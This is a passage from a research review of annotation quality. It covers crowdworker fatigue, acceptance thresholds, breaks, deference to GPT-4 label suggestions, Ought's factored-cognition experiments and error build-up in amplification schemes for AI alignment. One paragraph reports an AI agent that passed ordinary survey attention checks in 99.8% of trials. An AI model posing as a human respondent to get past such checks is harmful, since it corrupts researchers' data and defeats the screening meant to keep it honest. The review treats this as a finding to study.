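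Response times can reveal workers who answer before they could have read the item. In *Response latency as an indicator of optimizing in online questionnaires*, Callegaro, Bhola and colleagues (2009) compared careful people with satisficers on a web-based personality test and found that the careful ones spent longer on the early questions. But a minimum time would also exclude fast readers and experienced workers, and anyone can leave an item on screen while doing something else. A worker who skims only the hard items will have an unremarkable average time, because they spend no longer on those items than on the easy ones.

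Checking whether a worker slows down on hard items would be more informative. The Setswana students spent nearly the same time on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on, which could mean they were skimming. It could also mean that each student found the answer obvious but they chose different answers.

Checking for long runs of identical labels catches workers who give everything the same label, as long as the threshold allows for how common that label is. When two labels are equally common and the items are in random order, a careful worker will produce about one run of ten or more in 1,000 items. If 80% of items deserve the same label, there will be about 21 such runs (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰). A threshold that suits the first job would flag every careful worker in the second. The check also misses workers who click at random, because their runs are of normal length.

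A worker can pass all three checks by answering the clear items properly, keeping a steady pace and guessing on the rest. Repeating items would help expose this, since guesses change between showings, but not if the worker always gives hard items the most common label. Language models pass standard checks even more easily, because the checks were designed to catch people who weren't reading, and a model processes all the text. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires on its own, and it passed ordinary attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

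### What workers report

Labelling workers have told journalists that the job is "boring, repetitive, never-ending work" and that they do it for the money. Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) cite these accounts in *Paintings, Not Noise* and note that researchers seldom ask workers about their experience. In a review of articles on interactive labelling systems, 85% reported speed or accuracy, but only 35% reported anything about users, such as their boredom or motivation.

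Knaeble and colleagues tested whether the order of the work affects how monotonous it feels. They recruited 176 Mechanical Turk workers for a job in which each image needed several labels. Some workers dealt with one label at a time across the images, some finished one image before moving to the next, and some got a random mixture. Workers found the job most varied when it was sorted by label, although the random order was mathematically the most varied. Shuffling items to cancel out order effects may therefore make the job feel more monotonous.

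Workers also worry about losing pay for work they have done properly. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 437 comments by Mechanical Turk workers about the site's participation agreement and identified having work rejected as a major risk. Workers blamed unfair rejections on unclear instructions, badly designed tasks, technical errors and dishonest requesters, and had little means of appeal. They protected themselves by avoiding requesters they didn't know, warning one another about bad ones and choosing low-risk tasks. Under those conditions, a job full of ambiguous items is risky, and a worker who takes it has more reason to guess which answer the requester will accept than to work out which is right.

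## Experiments with acceptance rules, breaks and time limits

Trials of remedies can help explain why quality falls. If workers aim only for what a requester will accept, stricter acceptance rules should produce better answers from the same workers. Breaks should help more than strict rules if the problem is tiredness or boredom. These inferences depend on quality having fallen in the first place, which few of the trials established.

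### Stricter rules, similar scores

After analysing the Visual Genome logs, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether short phrases, such as "the zebras have stripes", were true of parts of images. Each task had 58 yes/no questions, including three gold questions, and took about four minutes. A worker's score was the share of their last 30 gold questions that they had answered correctly. If the score fell below a threshold, the worker was not paid for that task unless they had answered all three of its gold questions correctly.

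The researchers randomly assigned each worker a threshold of 70% or 96%. Some workers could see their score, while others learned only whether each task had passed. The median worker in a pilot had scored 95.5%, so a typical worker had to do slightly better to meet the 96% threshold but could be much less careful and still meet the 70% one. In total, 1,134 workers answered 676,628 questions.

| Threshold | Score | Workers | Average score | Tasks per worker |
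|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | hidden | 300 | 93.3% | 10.4 |
| 70% | shown | 300 | 93.6% | 10.7 |
| 96% | hidden | 267 | 94.2% | 9.9 |
| 96% | shown | 267 | 95.2% | 10.1 |

Among workers who did more than five tasks, neither the threshold (*p* = 0.45) nor showing the score (*p* = 0.13) had a significant effect on accuracy. People who knew that 70% was enough to get paid still scored about 94%.

Average scores are still about 1.25 points higher under the strict rule. With a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points within each group and about 670 workers in the test, a gap that size should have been significant, so the averages and the test may cover different workers. Even if the gap is real, it is small and could exist because weaker workers left.

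Many workers left, and Hata and colleagues found that they dropped out soonest when the rule was strict and they could see their score. Most of that group stopped after falling below 96%. Under the visible 70% rule, almost everyone who fell below the threshold carried on, and many brought their score back above 96%. The average number of tasks per worker barely reflects this difference, because a few people who did very many tasks raise it. The researchers compared the logarithms of the task counts, which reduces the influence of those few.

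Leaving was often a sensible decision. The strict rule allows only one mistake in 30 gold questions. Someone who answers 95% of them correctly, with mistakes falling at random, will meet it with probability

$$0.95^{30} + 30 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{29} \approx 0.55$$

Even with the exception for three correct answers, that person would have about one task in nine rejected. Each rejection costs the worker pay and lowers their approval rate.

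These departures can improve a dataset even if no worker becomes more accurate. Suppose half the workers are 98% accurate, half are 90% accurate, and everyone does ten tasks under a lenient rule. The labels are 94% accurate. If a strict rule makes the weaker half leave after two tasks and the stronger half do 18 each, accuracy rises to (18 × 98 + 2 × 90) / 20 = 97.2%. If the rule hardly affects individual accuracy, as in this experiment, a requester who wants better labels has to change who does the work. Hata and colleagues therefore recommend identifying good workers early, then giving them fewer gold questions.

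That advice depends on what the gold questions measured, and the researchers had deliberately made them obvious. One paired a picture of a woman in a white dress with the phrase "A very tall sailboat", which is easy to reject at a glance. The scores come entirely from these questions, which made up 34,998 of the 676,628 answers. Carelessness on subtler questions wouldn't have affected the scores, so neither threshold gave workers a reason to take care over them. The experiment is good evidence that workers kept looking at the pictures, but it doesn't measure how closely they looked.

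### Rushing on easy and hard images

*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022) helps show how much careless labelling can go unnoticed when the questions are easy. The researchers recruited 24 people, most of whom had never labelled data, through a company. Each person labelled 100 handwritten digits, 100 pictures of clothing and 100 handwritten Japanese characters that even Japanese readers find hard to make out. Twelve worked quickly, with a five-second timer and instructions to guess when unsure. The other twelve worked carefully, with no time limit and one and a half times the pay.

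| | Time, quick | Time, careful | Accuracy, quick | Accuracy, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 42 s | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Clothing | 5 min 6 s | 6 min 58 s | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Japanese characters | 5 min 37 s | 10 min 13 s | 58.1% | 60.1% |

The two groups were equally accurate on the digits, so gold questions that easy could not have distinguished them. Care made a significant difference only on the clothing, and barely so, with twelve people per group. On the Japanese characters, careful workers took nearly twice as long and scored two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra time probably doesn't help much when workers can't read the script.

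A loss of effort is therefore most likely to show up as lower accuracy on items of medium difficulty. Visual Genome's workers mostly judged plain facts about pictures, so they could have become less careful over the months without making many more mistakes.

Chang and colleagues trained three simple image classifiers on each group's labels. On clothing images, the classifiers trained on the careful labels were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate.

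The researchers also compared the first and last 50 images of each type. Careful workers' accuracy on clothing rose from 73.7% to 80.0% while they took about 30% less time, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness. On the Japanese characters, they spent longer on the second half and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.3%, though the change wasn't statistically significant. The session lasted under an hour. Because the two groups differed in instructions, timing and pay, the experiment can't show which of these made people more careful.

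### Limits on viewing time

Another way to control pace is to fix how long each image stays on the screen. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) wanted to make the length of a job predictable, so that a flat fee would give workers a fair hourly wage. They trained 30 workers from Prolific to recognise ten dog breeds, then tested each on 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, depending on the worker's group. Workers could answer only after it disappeared, but had no time limit for doing so.

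With two easily confused breeds of terrier counted as one, average accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at 1,000 and 96.0% at 2,500. Lim and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the dip at the longest setting, and four people in that group complained about waiting too long. However, with only about ten people per group, one or two poor performers could produce a gap of two points. The researchers tested each group against workers on CIFAR-10H, an older set of labels for small photographs, but did not test the groups against one another.

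Slower answers aren't always more accurate. In the CIFAR-10H records, Lim and colleagues found that 2,425 workers spent longer on the images they got wrong than on those they got right, while 118 did the reverse. People presumably slow down when they find an image hard, so an annotator who speeds up over a batch may be finding the images easier.

Voting removed most mistakes caused by very short viewing times but left many images without a label. The researchers repeatedly drew three workers from the 100-millisecond group and kept an image only if enough of them agreed. The resulting labels were 99.6% accurate, but only 161 of the 250 images received one, compared with 212 when workers saw the images for 1,000 milliseconds. The images that fail such a vote are probably hard ones, such as those with a small dog. Workers who saw small-dog images for 100 milliseconds identified only 69% of them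 correctly.

A fixed viewing time could be useful for studying long runs because workers can't finish sooner by looking at each image more briefly. If accuracy still fell, a faster pace could not be the cause. Lim and colleagues report no major fatigue effects, but they base this on charts of five workers from each group in a session planned to last under 45 minutes. Two of the five in the 100-millisecond group became less accurate, at about the same point.

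They also conclude from a mood questionnaire that workers prefer shorter limits. For that comparison they report a Kruskal–Wallis *H* of 737, which is impossible with one observation from each of 30 people, because *H* can't exceed the number of observations minus one. The analysis must have counted each worker many times, which makes the preference look far more certain than it is.

### Breaks, diversions and interruptions

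Giving people breaks is a more direct test of whether they are tired or bored. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, offered Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's work on one of three tasks. For each task, 30 people worked without breaks, 30 occasionally got a comic to read, and 30 got a game that let them gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers adjusted pay so that breaks didn't change people's earnings.

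They measured engagement by how long people chose to stay. Converting their regression coefficients into ratios gives the amount of work people did compared with those who had no breaks:

| Task | With the game | With the comic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times | 4.6 times |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 times (not significant) | 2.8 times |
| Identifying what an image shows | 0.5 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |

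Breaks helped most on the task that required the most reading. On the quick image task, the game seems to have made people leave, though this result was the weakest of the significant ones (*p* = 0.042). Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that a break works better when it resembles the work, because switching to something very different takes effort.

People worked slightly faster and more accurately with breaks, but neither change was significant. Boredom therefore seems to affect how long people are willing to work, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes their answers worse. Thirty people per group may be too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

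Departures can also distort the results of experiments with breaks. If breaks keep tired people working who would otherwise have left, their mistakes could cancel out an improvement among everyone else. A trial could avoid this by paying everyone to finish the same number of tasks and then comparing accuracy on the last hundred. Without such a test, a requester who adds comics to a job may mainly be getting longer runs from each worker.

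*Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions* (Dai and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had similar results. It used the same three kinds of task and offered workers a dice game or an instalment of a story about every ten minutes. Workers could skip these diversions. On the Wikipedia task, the game and the story each raised retention by about 20%. On the task of merging database entries, the story had a similar effect, but the game had none. On the image task, diversions lowered retention at first and raised it later. They did not affect accuracy on any task.

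Changing the work itself might also relieve monotony, but the evidence is limited. Allen and Gadiraju had 717 crowdworkers switch between ways of entering answers, in 16 combinations. Switching affected how long the tasks took, but not the workers' accuracy or how demanding they found the work. This tests a change of movement more than a change of mental work, since people can think about a question the same way whether they answer with a mouse or a gesture.

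Workers also interrupt themselves, for example by switching to another job in a different window. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* (2016) found some indications that more frequent switching made performance worse. Workers who were detected multitasking saw a message encouraging them to stay focused, and this reduced switching. Unlike a gold question, the message takes no time from workers who are already concentrating.

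Task size may affect how much harm an interruption does. *Break It Down* compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription jobs with the same jobs split into small pieces. The split jobs took longer overall but produced better results, and the researchers suggest that they may also withstand interruptions better. Variety might therefore help when it comes at a natural stopping point but do harm when it interrupts a train of thought, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

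### Suggestions from a language model

Many projects now have a language model suggest labels for people to check, to reduce the work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 theme labels. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the text, and some saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

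The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, and people with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time.

Annotators adopted most of the labels GPT-4 suggested. The majority vote included 81–87% of GPT-4's labels when annotators could see them, compared with 40% when they couldn't. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A project manager tracking agreement would mistake this for a large improvement in quality, even though the annotators were agreeing more because they followed the same model.

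The assisted labels also made the model look better. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority labels, its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons.

Easy check questions again did not reveal the change. The researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and labelers got about 12% of them wrong, with no significant difference between the groups.

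The experiment has no independent answer key, so some of the changes may have been corrections. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project in several languages, reports that a model sometimes caught labels people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" In the New York conversations, people applied the label for basing decisions on data to four excerpts without GPT-4's suggestions and to 19 with them. They might have overlooked 15 real cases without the suggestions, or they might have accepted GPT-4's broader interpretation of the label. If GPT-4 was wrong, the people who accepted its suggestions made correlated errors.

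In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment, using a task that had correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some people only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections were less engaged and more likely to accept wrong figures. Survey respondents behave similarly when they learn that answering "yes" leads to more questions.

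This result suggests that people do hold back effort when one answer takes more work than another. But a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. Dividing items among both sceptics and enthusiasts might therefore help more than paying everyone extra, although the experiment didn't test this.

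Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether deference grows over a long run. Schroeder and colleagues gave most people 20 excerpts, which took about 35 minutes, and Beck and colleagues gave people only ten tables. Tired annotators might accept more suggestions because agreeing takes less effort, or they might notice more of the model's mistakes and come to trust it less.

Some projects try to prevent deference to model suggestions by changing when annotators see them. In *WhoSaidIt*, which collected labels for more than 10,000 items, annotators made their own judgment before the model's answer appeared. This keeps the first label independent, but annotators still do all the work the suggestions were meant to save.

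## Experiments that split a problem among many people

In an ordinary labelling project, a careless answer spoils one item, but when people share a single problem, others build on each answer and may have no way to check it. Ought ran two public experiments to see how much people can achieve together when each has only part of the problem. Other teams have split up work for practical purposes, such as writing exam questions or summarising novels. None of these projects set out to measure decline over a long run, but in several of them quality fell for other reasons, and the drop could easily be mistaken for that kind of decline.

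### A relay of programmers

In the relay game, a programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then handed it to the next player, along with a shared document of notes and code. The format suits puzzles that might take one person an afternoon, such as finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. Few people could get far on such a puzzle in ten minutes, so progress depended on what each player left for the next.

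In total, 103 programmers attempted 40 problems and solved four. One chain ran to 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and the program still had a one-line bug at the end.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation when a turn lasts ten minutes. Catching up on earlier players' work seems to have been a bigger problem. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

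A late turn can therefore go worse than an early one even if both players are fresh, because the late player has more to read. If Ought had plotted progress against turn number, the curve might have looked like that of an annotator who was getting tired. The bug may have survived for a similar reason. A player has to know what the whole program is meant to do to see that a line is wrong, and ten minutes may not be long enough to find out.

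Solving four of 40 puzzles is a poor result, but it's hard to judge how poor without knowing how many the same programmers would have solved alone in the same total time. Some of the other 36 may also have needed only a few more turns.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's other experiment, published in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used a tree of claims instead of a chain of players. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a film review from the American critic Roger Ebert's collection and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes that undermined the claim.

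The judges didn't get to read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely the claim in it was to be true, from 0% to 100%. There were three versions of every argument:

- At depth 0, judges saw the main claim alone.
- At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, some judges checked whether quotes supported a subclaim, while others assumed that the subclaims were true and checked whether they supported the main claim.

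Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. More than half of the judgments were on the depth-2 trees, which had about four steps each. At least four people judged every step.

A tree passes only if all its steps pass. Ought rates each step by taking a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates, and the step passes if that rating is above a chosen threshold.

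One of the trees is about a film that China had banned. It claims that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement has reached the rest of the world. That is false, because what the reviewer was glad to see spread was the film's artistic view of history. The tree has four subclaims and so five steps. The ratings in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| Step | Ratings from four judges (%) | 25th percentile |
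|---|---|---|
| Do the quotes show that the reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history? | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 |
| Do they show that the reviewer stresses its criticism of Communism? | 55, 70, 75, 85 | 66.25 |
| Do they show that the reviewer describes a politically charged reception? | 70, 80, 85, 95 | 77.5 |
| Do they show that the reviewer is excited to see the film spread? | 65, 80, 90, 95 | 76.25 |
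| Do these four subclaims support the main claim? | 40, 60, 80, 90 | 55 |

With four ratings, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest rating to the second lowest. In the last row, that is 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 55. If the threshold is 50, the weakest step passes, so the whole tree passes and the false claim counts as true.

The last step is faulty because the subclaims establish that the film is political and that the reviewer is glad it is spreading, but not that the reviewer is glad because of the politics. Ought reports that the real judges overlooked this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotes from the review. If the most sceptical judge in the invented example had noticed the gap and answered 10% instead of 40%, the step's rating would have dropped to 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 47.5, and the whole tree would have failed.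 With this rule, the verdict can depend on whether one judge out of twenty reads one step closely.

### How well the method separated true claims from false

The two main measures of success are precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall, the share of true claims that the method accepts. Ought cared most about precision. For each depth, it picked the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

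| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

(The figures for depths 0 and 1 include two trees that had too few judgments at depth 2.)

Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes these results look better than they are. The depth-0 column shows how large this effect can be. The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. Their precision is still perfect, because only two claims passed and both were true. Two claims picked at random would both be true nearly a quarter of the time.

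At depth 2, the chosen settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. Raising the threshold to 29% made little difference, but precision was much lower at the 25th and 50th percentiles:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Calling every claim false would be right 51% of the time, so the last row is barely better than not holding the experiment.

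Ought also counted the trees with at least one very weak step, meaning one whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25%. Nine of the 25 false trees had such a step, compared with one of the 24 true trees. This comparison depends less on fine-tuning, and it suggests that people who see only one step of an argument can still sometimes find its flaw.

The experiment doesn't show that deeper trees work better. Eleven claims passed at each depth, and the depth-2 group contained just one more true claim. Some of the depth-2 judges also had more text to read than the depth-1 judges, which should have helped them. Ought accepts that the two depths may not differ, and that the claims were unusually favourable because the experts had chosen them to suit depth-2 trees.

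### Were the judges getting worse?

Judges' estimates for a single step often covered much of the scale from 0% to 100%. Tired or careless judges could produce this spread, but so could an unclear task, which is the explanation Ought prefers. A spread measured over the whole experiment can't show whether judges disagreed more at the end than at the beginning.

The mistakes give some support to Ought's explanation. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, nine false claims passed. Judges missed the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine trees, and the steps were too complex in eight (most trees had both problems). One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as an insult to adults. The clues to their age were scattered through the review, so no short quote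 could rebut the claim.

Twelve true claims failed at the same settings, and mistakes by the experts contributed substantially to eight of the failures. Some claims were ambiguous, and some trees offered weak evidence. Even a rested judge would have rejected many of these trees.

Some participants probably had runs long enough for the quality of their judgments to decline. Ought thanks nine participants by name for contributing many hours. If those nine made half of the 2,722 judgments, they averaged about 150 each. Every judgment came with a written explanation. Ought also let the number of judgments per step vary, partly to give participants a steady supply of work.

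The participant pool was so small that many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule around this, asked people whether they had seen related material that could affect their answer, and excluded their judgments if they said yes. Some people will have failed to notice or admit that they had. Someone who remembers a quote from another step has more than a fragment to work from, and may judge better as a result. Memory could therefore offset the effect of inattention on a judge's later answers, leaving their average quality unchanged.

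The instructions also changed slightly during data collection. Ought doubts that this affected the results, and it may be right, since the changes mostly made the instructions more specific. But people making early and late judgments had different instructions, which could explain part of any difference between those judgments.

Ought says its released data contain the trees, the evaluations and the participants' explanations, but does not mention times or participant identities. A researcher would need both to check whether each judge's estimates moved further from the experts' over the hours. Even with both, the effect of long hours would be hard to separate from that of familiarity, because judges came to know the trees better as they worked. Giving the same few steps from unfamiliar trees to some judges early and to others late would have been much more informative.

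### Errors that build up in book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied a version of the same idea to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their method is a simplified form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program, instead of a person, splits up the work. The program cuts a book into about 200 passages, and a language model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, repeating this until one summary covers the book. Human labelers trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two.

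Splitting the work saved a lot of time. A labeler took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single step in the tree.

Summary quality fell towards the top of the tree. To test the finished system, labelers read 40 recent books in full and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than those from any separate step. Just over 5% of summaries from the best model scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors from each level building up in the final summary.

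In one example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model, which had only the passage, summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Labelers judging the summary one level up could not have caught the mistake. Their instructions were to compare each summary with its direct input, not with the book, so they would have counted a summary that repeated the proposal as accurate.

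So labelers could do every step well and still approve a bad result. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting labelers look up the original text when the input was confusing might have helped. They decided against it because their models could take in only a limited amount of text and because it would have made the labelers' task harder.

Labelers also agreed with one another less when they found the input summaries less coherent. The project began with single passages and later moved up the tree, where the inputs were worse, so agreement would tend to fall over the months even if every labeler remained as careful as on the first day. The book project provides direct evidence that the quality of the material affected agreement, whereas harder tweets were only a possible explanation for falling agreement in the Setswana project.

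The labelers had long runs. Wu and colleagues thank 42 of them by name and report enough total work for about 100,000 example summaries and comparisons, or about 2,400 per labeler. Comparisons of passages took about 1.8 minutes each when labelers did three on the same text, and writing a summary of a passage took 6.5 minutes, including reading time.

OpenAI also took more care over its labelers than a typical requester on Mechanical Turk. It trained them and paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on finished work, and the first could respond. These are sensible precautions against decline, but there is no way to tell how well they worked, because the published scores compare models, levels of the tree and amounts of training data, not the work of individual labelers over time.

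The team did see one effect of repetition. Labelers who wrote several summaries of the same passage at different lengths produced very similar ones, so the team soon stopped asking for multiple summaries. It still collected several comparisons per passage to save reading time, accepting that the answers would be more closely correlated.

### Small pieces for one person or for several

Dividing a task sometimes reduces errors, as it did for the 110 participants in *Break It Down*. Those who did arithmetic added up the prices on a receipt, both all at once and one line at a time with a running total. The share of wrong totals fell from roughly 10% to 5% when they worked line by line. Across all three kinds of job in the study, 77% of participants preferred working in small pieces.

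But each participant did all the pieces, and the running total contained everything needed for the next step. The experiment supports using small steps, which is half of factored cognition, but it doesn't test the other half, giving those steps to different people. The session took less than half an hour, too short to show whether small steps become tedious.

In *QASC*, Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) had the opposite experience when they divided a writing job between people. They wanted multiple-choice science questions that require combining two facts. For example, uneven heating of air produces wind, and wind can generate electricity, so a question might ask what uneven heating of air is useful for. At first, one group of workers wrote questions with correct answers, and another group added wrong answers that could fool a computer program.

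Both groups submitted poor work. Khot and colleagues believe a simple checklist wasn't enough to keep the first group from writing unreasonable questions. They think the second group wasn't in the mindset of the question writers, so its wrong answers had too little to do with the subject.

The team then combined the two jobs into one longer task, despite its earlier worry that the whole job would overwhelm workers. Quality improved, but the new version also had many more examples and automatic checks that gave instant feedback at each stage. The team didn't test the changes separately, so the examples and checks may have made more difference than keeping the work with one person.

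Khot and colleagues also believe that the longer task let workers become fluent and submit many questions of consistent quality. The 62 workers wrote 11,021 questions, an average of 178 each. They earned $1.25 a question, or about $15 an hour, which implies around five minutes per question and 15 hours per worker. The average worker took part in more than three of the eight batches.

If the team is right about fluency, these long runs helped. The team checked each batch before starting the next, but for each batch it reported only the numbers of questions and workers, not quality. A fall in quality in the last two batches would have been hard to interpret anyway, because by then the team had relaxed its requirements and admitted workers with weaker records.

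The receipt and science-question results may both reflect how much each piece of work depends on things the worker can't see. A running total is much easier to pass on than an idea for a question. The relay game fits this explanation too, since players did well when they inherited a self-contained job. The explanation is still a guess, because the studies also differ in their workers, tasks and checks. It also points to a disagreement about remedies, since Ought wanted to simplify complex steps by building larger trees, while the QASC team got better work by giving each person more of the problem.

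### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes experiments like Ought's as evidence that factoring fails. He also argues that new experiments are a slow and expensive way to test it, and that ordinary life already offers far more evidence. For factoring to be a workable route to aligned AI, most real intellectual problems would have to split well. He thinks the approach has already failed if it's easy to keep finding problems that people are bad at splitting.

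Defenders of the approach usually reply that Ought's participants had no training in this way of working and that they tried few problems. They add that nobody expected a small group to solve hard problems without further help. Ought had ideas for that help, including much larger trees, automatic ways of splitting questions and a store of reusable strategies. It had also looked for tasks on which success would support a case for safety, so failure on one of them doesn't show that the whole approach is impossible.

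This is a fair defence against the relay result. One experiment with forty puzzles and strangers passing notes to one another is too little evidence to judge every way of dividing up a problem. But Ought's experiment with film reviews was small too, which makes its modest success less impressive. Larger experiments would have helped, and Ought said it hoped to reach depth-5 trees and claims about whole collections of books. Owain Evans, one of its researchers, shared the film-review results on the forum LessWrong in January 2020. The only comment came from Wei Dai, who could find no later update and asked what had happened.

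Training the participants would also bring back the problem of long runs, because few projects would train someone for only ten minutes of work. OpenAI trained its labelers and collected an average of about 2,400 judgments from each. A version of Ought's experiments with trained participants would probably need similar runs, and the researchers would have to record who made each judgment and when.

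## What declining judges would do to an amplification scheme

If judges' work got slightly worse over long runs, an amplification scheme's final answers might be almost as good, or they might become useless. This depends on where in the scheme the decline occurs and, even more, on whether the judges start making the same mistakes.

### Four places where decline could enter

In ideal HCH, fatigue can't build up from one question to the next, because each question goes to a new copy of Hugh who answers only that one. A copy might still tire while working on a question that takes hours. Each copy also starts in whatever state the machine imitates, so if it imitates Hugh at the end of a long shift, every copy in the tree starts out tired.

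Experiments with real people have no such reset. If 50 participants did the 10,101 quarter-hours of work in Ought's thought experiment, each would work for about 50 hours, long enough to get bored, learn shortcuts or change their standards.

A trained model can replace the human judges, and each call to it can start afresh. But it learns from examples that people produced, perhaps thousands each, so it can also learn habits they picked up late in a batch.

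People also have to check the trained system. If most of its outputs are fine, they are looking for something rare, and in the dot experiments, rarity alone changed what people counted as "blue."

### Twenty steps that must all be right

Suppose an answer depends on 20 yes/no judgments, and a single mistake makes it wrong. If each judgment is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If long hours lower the judges' accuracy by 1.5 points, to 93.5%, the figure falls to 26%. Visual Genome's describers declined by about that much over months of work, though it hardly affected that dataset.

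Now let five people judge each step and keep the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

If five judges vote independently on each step, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time when each judge is 95% accurate and 0.25% of the time when accuracy falls to 93.5%. The chance of getting all 20 steps right then drops from 98% to 95%, so the decline does little harm when judges vote.

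Majority voting helps much less if the judges share mistakes. Suppose that all five give the same wrong answer on 2% of steps, and that on the rest each is 95% accurate and errs independently. The majority is then right on a given step with probability 0.98 × 0.9988, or about 0.979, and all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.979²⁰, or about 65%.

| Judges' mistakes | Accuracy of each judge | All 20 right, one judge per step | All 20 right, majority of five |
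|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 36% | 98% |
| Independent | 93.5% | 26% | 95% |
| Independent | 93.1% | 24% | 94% |
| Shared by all five on 2% of steps | 93.1% | 24% | 65% |

The last two rows describe judges who are equally accurate as individuals (0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931), so a representative set of gold questions would give both groups the same average score. Yet the voting scheme fails about six times as often when some of the mistakes come from shared drift as when they all come from scattered carelessness. Hiring more judges wouldn't help much with shared drift, because the shared mistakes alone limit the success rate to 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

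These figures assume that every step is necessary, that all steps are equally hard and that nobody catches a mistake later. They also assume that the shared mistakes are spread randomly across steps. If those mistakes all fell within one subject that made up 2% of problems, the scheme would still get about 96% of problems right, but it would fail every time on that subject.

A shared problem may also mislead only some of the judges. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general model, in which a "shared failure" only raises each voter's chance of being wrong. If the five judges guess independently on the difficult 2% of steps, all 20 steps succeed about 80% of the time.

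It is still unclear how much human drift is shared. The dot experiments moved people's standards in a common direction, while the two readers of "rather than" showed no common trend. A project could reduce the risk of shared drift by giving each step to people at different stages of their shifts. If one judge has been working for six hours and the other four have just started, the four can outvote the tired one. This wouldn't help if all five had misunderstood their instructions in the same way.

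### Reliability amplification

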